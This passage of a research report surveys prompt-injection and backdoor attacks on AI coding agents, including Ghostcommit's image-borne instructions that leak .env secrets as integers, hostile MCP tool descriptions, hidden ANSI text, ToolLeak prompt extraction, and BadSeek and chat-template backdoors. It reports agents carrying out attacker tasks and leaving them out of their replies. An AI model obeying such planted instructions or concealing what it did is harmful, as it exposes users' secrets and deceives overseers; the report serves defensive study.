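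### Secrets written as numbers

An attacker can also use the code an agent writes to carry data out of a project. In July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed Ghostcommit, an attack in which a coding agent publishes a project's passwords as a list of whole numbers. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* divides the attack into two stages.

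In the first stage, the attacker submits a pull request that adds a rules file and an image. The rules file mentions no secrets and only points the agent to the image, which contains the hostile instructions as readable text. A human reviewer is unlikely to open an image that seems to be part of the documentation. According to Hyrax's *Ghostcommit and HalluSquatting* (2026), two automated reviewers, CodeRabbit and Bugbot, also did not flag the pull request. CodeRabbit skips such images by default. The pull request passed even when the researchers put the words "malicious prompt injection" in the image.

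The second stage begins when a developer asks a coding agent for a routine piece of code, perhaps days later. The agent reads the rules file, opens the image and follows the instructions to read the project's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and write its contents into the new code as integers. Antipov (2026), in *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта*, reports a run in which Cursor, using Claude Sonnet, wrote 311 integers that converted back into an exact copy of the file. The developer gets working code, but if they publish it, the attacker can recover the passwords from the integers.

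This attack mainly deceives the scanners that many projects use to stop developers from publishing passwords by accident. These scanners look for secrets in their usual form and don't convert lists of numbers back into text. A person might notice 311 numbers that the rest of the code never uses. The agent's record of its work contains a clearer clue, which is that the agent opened a password file for an unrelated task. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) recommends monitoring agents for unusual attempts to read such files and restricting their access to secrets.

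ASSET tested eleven combinations of client and model. Hyrax reports that Cursor leaked the file with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Composer-2, and that Google's Antigravity leaked it with Sonnet and two Gemini models. Claude Code refused with all three Claude models tested, including Sonnet. When Antigravity ran Claude Opus, the model wrote the secret into the code, then detected the trick and deleted the secret.

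NSFOCUS and Malwarebytes both conclude that the client mattered more than the model. The Sonnet results support this, since Sonnet leaked the file in two clients and refused in a third. But only two models in the reported results, Sonnet and Opus, ran both in Claude Code and in another client, which is limited evidence that the client matters more in general. The results do show that a model's behaviour in one client is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, which matters when predicting how an agent will treat a hostile tool.

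Ghostcommit works only if somebody accepts the pull request, which may be easier to achieve than it sounds. ASSET looked at 6,480 pull requests in 300 very active public projects and found that 73% of the accepted ones had received no substantive review from a person or a program. But that figure covers all contributors, and a stranger's pull request may well get more attention than a colleague's. The group also built a reviewing program that examines images as well as text. In a test on 80 new pull requests, it caught 49 of the 50 attacks and flagged none of the 30 harmless ones.

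An MCP tool can also return images, so the tool's author could send a similar instruction without a pull request or a rules file. The reported tests used only images stored in the project, so they don't show whether the clients would treat an image from a tool the same way.

### Additions from the vendor

Agents can also add unrequested content when no attacker is involved. In March 2026, a colleague of the software developer Zach Manson asked Copilot to fix a typo in a pull request. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Is Now Injecting Ads Into Pull Requests On GitHub*, Copilot fixed it and also added a sentence to the pull request's description recommending Raycast, another company's search tool, for starting Copilot tasks. A GitHub search found the same sentence in more than 11,000 pull requests. Neowin put the number of pull requests with similar promotional messages at over 1.5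 million.

GitHub denied that these were advertisements. In a statement quoted by Windows Central, it blamed a "programming logic issue" that had made a tip about Copilot appear in the wrong place, and said it had removed such tips from pull request comments. Windows Latest (2026) reported that Raycast's developers denied having an advertising deal with Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Windows Central argued that many users would call the tips advertisements anyway.

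The sentence was visible, so it doesn't belong in any row of the table. It could still mislead readers about who wrote it, because it appeared in a description that a person had posted. This bothered Manson most. TechSpot quotes Manson's complaint that Copilot could edit other users' descriptions and comments at all, an ability Manson hadn't known about and saw no valid use for.

GitHub's explanation suggests that Copilot's own software inserted the tips, rather than the model following an instruction in its context. A vendor doesn't need prompt injection, because it writes the client and the client's instructions. But the pull request would look the same to a reader if a hostile tool had told the agent to recommend a product. GitHub could stop the tips for everyone, and began doing so within hours of the complaints. With a hostile tool, the developer would first have to work out which connected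 tool was responsible.

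## Why the user often does not notice

Before opening the new file, a developer who has connected the formatting tool could notice something odd in the client's approval request, if there is one, in its record of the agent's steps, or in the agent's final reply. Each of these leaves out information the developer would need.

### Approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Each prompt covers one action and doesn't show what led the agent to propose it. The developer has just requested the date parser, so they will probably say yes when the agent asks to create a file for it.

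Confirmation prompts can also hide important parts of the action. When Invariant Labs used an addition tool to steal private keys, Cursor asked the user to confirm the call. But the dialog showed only a short name for the tool, and even the expanded view did not show the full input, which contained a key. Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability* describes a similar problem in the dialog for installing an MCP server, where the end of a long command was out of view.

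According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show the raw command on a single line. Programmers can often judge such a command, but other people usually can't. Some products just ask whether to allow the action, without giving even programmers enough information to judge it.

Users may not be able to tell what a command will do, even when they see all of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a permission prompt to run a project's setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. The study examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports are in both groups).

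### Approval as a habit

People who see a lot of prompts tend to stop reading them, a habit security researchers call approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most prompts are for safe commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything.

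Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than a real developer because they weren't working on their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them.

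Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since August 2026. It mainly targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Adding a comment at the top of a new file doesn't fall into any of these categories.

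Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overrate their own attention, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher than a third.

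Clearer prompts would help, but people also approve unwanted actions they understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying airport lounge access, went beyond the assigned task. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

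The participants who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Nearly all of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that action, the approval rate was about 32%. No attacker was involved, but a tool's author could exploit the same willingness by asking for something that looks useful.

### The record of steps

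The record of steps can show which tools the agent called, what it sent them and what they returned. The record begins after the client has put together the starting context, so it may not contain the tool descriptions that influenced those steps. In the email attack, for example, the record showed the wrong address but not where it came from.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% of respondents said they check logs, reasoning or other traces of an agent's work, but this figure doesn't show how much of the record they read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, argue that such records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. An agent can also give parts of its work to other agents, and one developer told Salerno and colleagues that it was impossible to see what those other agents were doing.

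Clients shorten the record of an agent's actions to make it readable. In early 2026, Claude Code stopped showing detailed file activity in its default view. Tessl, a software company, reported that users objected because knowing which files the agent reads helps them catch mistakes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News, explaining that users could still see full file paths in a more detailed mode and reveal further details with a keystroke. That spring, Anthropic also turned off summaries of the model's reasoning by default in interactive sessions.

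These choices are reasonable for most users, but they can hide clues. For example, a developer who sees only that the agent read some files would not see that it opened the password file, which would reveal the Ghostcommit attack.

A hostile tool can also change what appears on the screen. Many coding agents run in a terminal, a text window that uses special codes to set colours and move the cursor. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* shows that a tool can include these codes in its text to make part of it invisible, replace it with other text or clear the screen, while the model still receives all of the text.

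In one test, a tool returned a description of the user's computers that looked harmless but contained an invisible claim that one of them had to download its Python software from a particular server. When the user later asked a question, Claude Code gave bad advice that included that server, and the user could not see the text that had caused it.

Trail of Bits tested Claude Code version 0.2.76 in 2025, so the result may not apply to current versions. A client can prevent this trick by disabling the codes before it displays a tool's text. A developer who opens the text in an ordinary code editor will also see the codes.

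### Covert and overt success

Many users will read only the final reply. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) measured how often that reply would reveal an attack. They call a successful attack *overt* if the reply reveals it and *covert* if it doesn't.

For each run $i$, let $s_i = 1$ if the agent carries out the attacker's task and $a_i = 1$ if its final reply discloses this. Over $n$ runs, the two rates are

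$$\text{covert rate} = \frac{|\{i : s_i = 1,\ a_i = 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{overt rate} = \frac{|\{i : s_i = 1,\ a_i = 1\}|}{n}$$

Every successful attack is one or the other, so

$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{covert rate} + \text{overt rate}$$

For example, one existing attack succeeded in 37.62% of runs on Qwen3-235B, covertly in 29.72% and overtly in 7.90%.

The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work, banking, travel planning and messaging. They ran 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks on Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind today's best models. In each run, the attacker's instruction was in a tool result.

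Another model, GPT-4o, judged the replies. It counted a successful attack as overt if the reply mentioned something found only in the attacker's task, such as an unfamiliar account number, or described an action outside the user's request. In unclear cases it chose covert, which could have inflated the covert rate. To check this, two people and a second model labelled 500 of the successful runs. GPT-4o found 198 covert cases, the people found 201 and the second model found 214. The totals are close, but the judges could still have disagreed about individual runs.

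An attack can succeed often but rarely stay hidden. On Llama 3.3 70B, one attack succeeded in 32.14% of runs but had a covert rate of only 2.63%, while another succeeded in 22.02% and had a covert rate of 11.80%. A benchmark that reports only the attack success rate would make the first look more dangerous, even though users were much more likely to notice it.

No users took part in the experiment, so the overt rate measures how often the reply contained a clue, and some people would have missed the clue.

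### Why the reply leaves things out

Lee and colleagues analysed 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks to find out what separates covert from overt successes. In 70.92% of the overt cases, the agent finished after carrying out the attacker's task, while in 67.70% of the covert cases it returned to the user's task before replying.

Combining these percentages with the paper's success rates gives the number of runs of each kind:

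| After the attacker's task, the agent... | Covert | Overt | Share covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the user's task | 675 | 317 | 68% |
| Finished there | 322 | 773 | 29% |

The agents in these tests used a form of the agent loop called ReAct. Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to how this loop ends. The model writes its reply straight after its latest step and tends to summarise that step. If it has just changed the user's password for the attacker, it is likely to report the change. If it has since gone back to adding up the user's spending, it is likely to report the total, and it may leave out the password change without trying to deceive anyone.

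This can't be the whole explanation, because about three in ten runs in each row showed the opposite pattern. In one of the paper's own examples, a user asks how much they spent in March. The agent reads the transactions and sends money to the attacker as its last tool call, but replies with only the March total. The wording of the attack may also affect what the agent does next and what it reports. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, an earlier version of the study, makes only the weaker claim that the split "aligns with" how ReAct agents report their actions.

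Lee and colleagues also showed that an attacker can deliberately make covert success more likely.

Dziemian and colleagues studied concealment in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. To win, a participant usually had to get the agent to do something harmful and hide it in the final reply. In some scenarios, the agent also had to give the user a false explanation. When agents did the harmful thing, the share of replies that also met the competition's criteria ranged from about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants were trying to hide their attacks, so these figures don't show how often agents stay silent by default.

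The results from Lee and colleagues may not carry over directly to tool descriptions, where an instruction to stay silent can reach the agent before it starts work. They also tested only ReAct agents and single requests, and they note that the user might discover the attack later in a longer conversation. AgentDojo's tasks don't include programming.

### Hidden content in a requested file

In most of these tests, the attacker wanted a separate action, such as a payment. But the formatting tool's comment is part of a file that the developer requested, and the agent writes it in the same step as the rest of the date parser. The agent therefore has no separate attacker's task to finish on or return from. A reply such as "I've written a module that parses dates" can accurately describe the latest step without mentioning the comment.

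Agents tend to report their latest step, which exposes many unwanted payments but doesn't help much with hidden content. Attacks that insert hidden content therefore probably go unnoticed more often than those that trigger payments. In Pillar's test, the agent didn't mention the added script, which fits that guess. But Lee and colleagues didn't measure this, and some agents do describe a new file in detail.

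In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Paris, and the attacker wants the agent to recommend a different hotel. The agent makes the booking and puts the recommendation in its reply, without a separate tool call. The paper counts this as overt because the recommendation is visible, but the user could easily take it for the agent's own advice. If the agent had been writing a travel guide, the same sentence could have gone into the guide without appearing in the reply.

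The approval prompt can be more useful against this kind of attack. Some clients show the exact changes when an agent edits a file, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* counts this among the most informative kinds of prompt. The formatting tool's comment would appear there, on the first line. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of respondents said they review an agent's changes themselves.

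Reviewers may become less thorough with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, and approval rates for human-written ones in the same projects fell over the same period. The study didn't measure whether reviewers missed more problems, so they may have just learned that the agents' work was usually fine. A tool backdoor with a rare trigger would give them the same impression, because the agent's work would be fine until the trigger appeared.

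## How often agents obey a hostile tool

Researchers measure how often agents obey a hostile tool by connecting one to an agent, making an ordinary request and counting the runs in which the agent follows the instructions in the tool's text. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model. Differences in the client and in the wording of the attack explain some of this range.

### The first large benchmark

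In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) published the first large set of success rates for tool poisoning. They wrote 1,312 test cases, with help from language models, for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total. Each case combines an ordinary request with an added tool whose description contains a harmful instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction with one of the server's genuine tools, as Cursor's agent did when it sent an email to the wrong address. The agent doesn't have to call the added tool.

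The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings. Four models were above 60%: o1-mini (72.8%), DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%), Phi-4 (70.2%) and GPT-4o-mini (61.8%). Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the agent had usually carried on with the user's task. In 18.9% of the failures it called the hostile tool itself, which the benchmark doesn't count as a success because the user could notice the call.

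Wang and colleagues checked which tool call the model requested after a single message, so their rates don't show whether the harm would have occurred. They also used a standard set of instructions from MCP's developers instead of a finished client such as Cursor. All the models they tested are now well behind the best ones, so *MCPTox* is mainly a record of how models behaved in mid-2025.

In one of the paper's side experiments, the researchers took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B obeyed these instructions 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for tool descriptions. A low rate can therefore mean that the attack was poorly suited to its place in the context, rather than that the model is safe.

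Shaikh and Montaruli mention two later benchmarks: the MCP Security Bench (MSB), which tests attacks at three stages of the protocol, and a set of 32 scenarios in which GPT-4o obeyed the hostile tool nearly every time.

### Eighteen models in July 2026

In their own, much more recent study, Shaikh and Montaruli checked what happened after the model requested a tool call. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using eleven frameworks and OpenAI's interface without a framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations. They planted a secret in a folder the agent could read, and most attacks tried to get the agent to contact a web server that the researchers controlled, so they could see what arrived.

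The overall attack success rate was 22.9%. The secret verifiably reached the server in only 12.1% of these successes, or about 2.8% of all runs with a verdict. In another 23.0% of the successes, the agent contacted the server without sending the secret. In the remaining 64.9%, the agent made a call the attacker wanted but nothing reached the server, mostly because the call went to a dummy tool that didn't send anything on. The 22.9% is therefore a reasonable measure of obedience but a poor estimate of how often data would leak.

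The models differed enormously:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the hostile description as the reason. Sonnet 5 obeyed only ten times, but in four of those it identified the text as a prompt injection and made the call anyway.

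DeepSeek-R1 obeyed 70.9% of the time in *MCPTox* but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, probably partly because the attacks were different. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure whether each model could complete the tasks without a hostile tool present, so a low rate could mean that a model uses tools badly. Their attacks were based on published techniques, and some models may have seen similar ones in training.

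When the researchers repeated the experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same outcome. If each run had been an independent draw with a 23% chance of success, only about 65% would have matched. An attack success rate is therefore closer to the share of situations in which the attack works than to the chance that it works on any one attempt. For a user in one of those situations, the attack will probably work repeatedly.

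The choice of framework made little difference on average, with nine frameworks between 23.4% and 26.1%. This makes sense, since they all pass tool descriptions to the model unchecked. Llama 4 Maverick's rate, however, differed by 36.5 percentage points between frameworks. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing call that an attack needed.

### The same model in different clients

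A finished client adds its own instructions, permission checks and way of loading tools to the framework it is built on. The ASSET group's Ghostcommit tests had suggested that these additions matter. The group's next attack, GhostSplice, gave a more striking example in August 2026.

GhostSplice spreads a hostile server's instructions over several messages, so that no single message contains the whole request. According to The Hacker News (2026), splitting the instructions in two raised average compliance from 42% to 82% across eleven models, which the researchers called directly, without a client. Compliance rose from 0% to 100% for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, so their resistance to one version of the attack did not predict how they would respond to another.

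The group also tried the attack in coding clients and reported that GPT-5.4 complied 90% of the time in Cursor, 100% in Codex's command-line version, and 0% in Claude Code. Claude Haiku 4.5 never complied when called directly but always complied in a Cursor test. The Haiku comparison is weaker evidence because the Cursor test also split the instructions into three pieces instead of two.

A model that scores 0% can still send out private data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 score 0% throughout the published table, but in one test Sonnet held back the obvious secrets and sent private source code with a live key written into it. All the tests used isolated projects with fake credentials, and they assume that the agent can read the files.

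Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared agents more systematically in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*. They attacked six coding clients (Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae) and in a revision repeated the tests on newer versions of all but Copilot. In each test, the user asked for a maze game, and a hostile tool was designed to make the agent run a command that would download and run a program. The strongest attack used both the tool's description and its result. For each client and model pair, the researchers made up to ten attempts and counted those in which the agent tried to run the command.

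| Client | Sonnet 4.5, old client | Sonnet 4.5, new client | Opus 4.7, new client | Gemini 3.1 Pro, new client | GPT-5.5, new client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Cursor | 100% | 20% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Windsurf | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Cline | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Trae | not tested | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0% |

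The first two columns of rates compare versions of each client running the same model. Claude Code and Cursor became much safer, but Windsurf and Cline did not. Xie and colleagues think this is because Claude Code and Cursor now load full descriptions only on demand, so the hostile description can't lead the model to call the tool. That is plausible, but the researchers compared whole versions of each client, so other changes between versions may have helped.

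The researchers call on-demand loading the decisive defence and the model's own resistance insufficient, but their results don't quite support that ranking. In Cline, which lacked on-demand loading, the attack always worked on Sonnet 4.5 but never on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7. In these tests, either a better client or a better model could stop the attack on its own. Users of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Cline, Windsurf or Trae had neither protection.

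Ten attempts is also a small number. An attack that works a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts about one time in eighteen.

A client's written instructions also seem to matter. With GPT-5 in the older versions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time in Cursor but only 20% in Cline and Trae. Xie and colleagues found that the instructions in Cline and Trae include a rule against running commands from outside sources without the user's confirmation, whereas Cursor had no such rule. But the rule didn't protect Cline when it used Sonnet 4.5. In the older Claude Code, a smaller model flagged the command as unsafe, but Sonnet 4.5 ran it anyway.

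To read these instructions, the researchers used a technique they call ToolLeak, in which a hostile tool gets the agent to copy its own hidden instructions into a tool call. ToolLeak recovered more text than any rival method in 18 of 25 client-model pairs.

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reaches a similar ranking, with Claude Code at low-to-medium risk and Cursor vulnerable, partly because Claude Code shows commands before it runs them. This is less reassuring given Anthropic's experiment, in which most professional testers approved a dangerous command that they could see.

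### Whether the effect lasts

Most of these tests end after one request, but a coding agent may work for hours. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a hostile description still works late in a long task, using tools designed to make the agent call them when a certain trigger appears.

Let $C_t$ be the context at round $t$ of a task with $T$ rounds, $a_t$ the tool that the agent calls in that round, and $T_m$ the hostile tool. Let $\phi(C_t) = 1$ when the trigger is present. An attack is $\epsilon$-persistent if

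$$\phi(C_t) = 1 \implies P(a_t = T_m \mid C_t) \ge \epsilon \quad \text{for every } t \in \{1, \dots, T\}$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the attack's minimum success rate, whichever round the trigger appears in. A 0.9-persistent attack works at least 90% of the time in every round. An attack that always works in round 2 but never in round 15 is 0-persistent.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 20-round task with a genuine search tool and a hostile tool disguised as a translator. The translator's description included an instruction to call the tool whenever a particular garbled passage appeared. The researchers put this passage into one search result, varied the round in which it appeared, and ran each version 20 times.

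For most of the reported models, the success rate of simple poisoning of this kind fell to nearly zero in the later rounds. Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the instruction from the start. The larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes followed it early on but soon stopped.

The description was still in the context in the late rounds, so the models must have failed to use it. To test this, the researchers began the model's reasoning with a few words that mentioned the garbled text. Qwen-2.5-7B then called the hostile tool about 90% of the time or more in every round. The model could still follow the instruction, but without those words it no longer applied the instruction to the garbled text. Zhou and colleagues also found that optimised attacks could restore much of the effect, including on newer models such as GPT-5.5.

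Even simple attacks don't always fade. Across seven other multi-round tasks, simple poisoning succeeded on average about 7% of the time with Qwen-2.5-7B but about 72% with the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are old, so the decline may look different in current ones.

For the formatting tool, this suggests that the comment might appear in the first few new files of a session and then stop. Relying on that would be unwise, because the trigger is the creation of a file, which an agent can hardly miss as it might a garbled passage. Starting a new conversation for each task could also renew the description's effect each time.

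### Are better instruction-followers easier to fool?

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, which they attribute to these models being better at following instructions. Yan and colleagues' 2023 comparison of Alpaca and text-davinci-003 suggested the same pattern. If this were a general rule, tool backdoors would become a bigger threat with every new model.

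*MCPTox* itself gives mixed evidence for the rule. Turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model's size. But size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the rates were 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion.

Newer results contradict the rule more clearly. Shaikh and Montaruli repeat the warning that models may become more vulnerable as they get better at following instructions. Mistral's models fit that pattern, since the newest and largest one obeyed hostile tools most often. Anthropic's models show the opposite pattern, with rates below 2% for the newest three and above 12% for two older ones. In Cline, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, and Sonnet 4.6 is unlikely to be that much worse at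 following its user's instructions. But none of these studies measured instruction-following separately, so they provide only indirect evidence about the rule.

A model needs some skill to carry out a hidden instruction, so weak models can look safe. Among capable models, it matters more whether developers have trained them to tell whose instructions to follow. For example, The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to resist attacks from GPT-Red, a model it built to attack other models repeatedly and adjust its attempts.

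After this training, GPT-5.6 Sol gave in to about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the hostile text comes from the user, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rate was 3.77% for indirect attacks, which are more relevant to hostile tools because they arrive through material such as web pages, files and tool responses. The direct-attack rate mostly shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist the attacker it had trained against.

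Anthropic's models have improved too. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test, at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeded in 5.5% of cases for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. For coding-task attacks that adapt to the model's responses, Digital Applied (2026) reports success rates of 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5.

Simula's independent *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Mythos 5 and its safeguards got worse at blocking prompt injection, and that the card's reassuring headline obscures this. Anthropic reports in the card that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on other agent safety tests. AI companies are hard to rank against one another because, as VentureBeat points out, they publish results from different tests.

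The setting can affect an attack's success as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Similarly, a 0% success rate for prompt injection in one setting does not establish that a model will resist it in others.

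A hostile tool's author also gets many attempts without extra work, because the tool's description enters the context of every conversation where the tool is connected. If an attack worked in 0.4% of conversations and the tool was connected in 10,000 of them, the attack would succeed about 40 times. Those successes would probably cluster among users with particular combinations of client, model and task.

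### Hidden content in the output

The formatting tool carries an instruction to add something to a file the user requested, and hardly any of the published rates cover that kind of instruction. The tool doesn't steal data, run a downloaded program or prompt the agent to call it.

When a hostile tool makes an agent add a comment to a new file, the main action is still what the user asked for. The most similar attacks in *MCPTox* change one detail of an action the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. These succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks that made the agent take a separate action succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the hostile tool's supposed function, and 26.7% when they didn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed detail is harder for models to recognise because the main action still matches the user's request.

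Promptfoo's *MCP Tool-Metadata Prompt Injection in Coding Agents* describes an evaluation closer to hidden content. It used hostile tool descriptions to try to make coding agents read files, run remote scripts and create deceptive links. Several clients accepted the descriptions without adequate checks. An agent can put a deceptive link in a document the user requested, where it may look like any other link.

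A current model would probably add a harmless comment more often than it would send away a private key. This fits the GhostSplice tests, where Sonnet 4.6 recognised the obvious secrets but not the key inside ordinary code, and a comment contains no secret to recognise. But a model that has learned to distrust any out-of-place instruction from a tool might refuse both requests, and the instruction not to mention the comment could make it more suspicious.

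A test would take little work. Researchers could connect the formatting tool to current clients, request a few hundred new files, and check the files for the comment and the replies for any mention of it. They could then use Lee and colleagues' covert success rate to measure how often the addition went unreported.

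## How tool backdoors compare with backdoors put in by training

A language model can add an unwanted script to a web page even when its context contains no hostile text. BadSeek, which a software developer released in February 2025, does this because of a change to its weights. It is a modified copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model with 7 billion parameters. When a user requests a web page, BadSeek includes a script tag that points to its developer's domain. On other requests it behaves almost exactly like the original model.

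### A hidden instruction in the weights

A model like this processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer passes lists of numbers, called hidden states, to the next, and the last layer's output determines the next word. The later layers never receive the original text, so they depend on what the first layer passes on.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes how BadSeek's developer trained a backdoor into the model's first layer. The developer prepared pairs of system prompts, one ordinary and one that also told the model to include the script. The developer ran the prompt with the extra instruction through the original first layer, recorded the hidden states, and then trained the first layer to produce those hidden states from the ordinary prompt.

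Let $h_w$ be the first layer with its original weights, $s$ an ordinary system prompt and $p$ the hidden instruction. The training looks for new weights $w'$ such that

$$h_{w'}(s) \approx h_w(s \oplus p)$$

The developer did not change the other layers, so they respond to $s$ as they would have responded to $s \oplus p$. The whole model $M(C; w')$ therefore behaves like $M(C \oplus p; w)$. Yan and colleagues had the same aim with virtual prompt injection in 2023, but they trained their model on examples of the answers they wanted. Training BadSeek took fewer than 100 system prompts and 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and required no examples of pages with the script.

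The developer calls the result reliable but gives no success rate. In another demonstration, BadSeek classified every email from the developer's domain as safe, however malicious it was. People could expose the hidden instruction by asking BadSeek what its instructions were, although the developer thinks further training would easily remove this clue.

A reader commented under the post that changing only the system prompt had a similar effect, and linked to an experiment in Dennis Kruyt's *Phishing with Large Language Models* (2025). Kruyt used a Qwen2.5-Coder model of the same size with its original weights, and instructed it in the system prompt to put a fixed piece of code, which only printed a message, into every Python program. When asked for a program that shows the date and time, the model wrote a working one that also contained the extra code. Some other models refused to add the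 code because it looked like a hidden payload.

The two models received much the same instruction, one through its weights and the other through its context. Pillar's Rules File Backdoor also used the context, and produced the same kind of script tag as BadSeek. Putting a backdoor in the weights takes more skill, but it leaves no written instruction for a user to find.

### Backdoors elsewhere in the model file

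A downloaded model file often contains more than weights. It usually has a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that an attacker can put a backdoor there. They altered the template so that it adds a hidden instruction $p$ at the start of the system prompt whenever the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If $T$ is the original template and $m$ is the conversation, the altered template $T'$ gives

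$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} p \oplus T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains the trigger} \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers tested this on 18 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In one test, a polite request for a precise answer triggered a hidden instruction to give wrong but plausible answers. Accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. The trigger phrase or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

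In another test, a request for references was the trigger for including the attacker's web address. The models included it in about 90% of trials when the address was visible and 81% when it was in a markup comment. They never included it without the trigger.

Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. The trigger was a phrase developers might well use when asking for an application to be made ready for production. In five runs without the phrase, the agent built a clean web application. In the five runs with it, the agent did the production work but also added a script tag to the page. It explained the production work without mentioning the tag.

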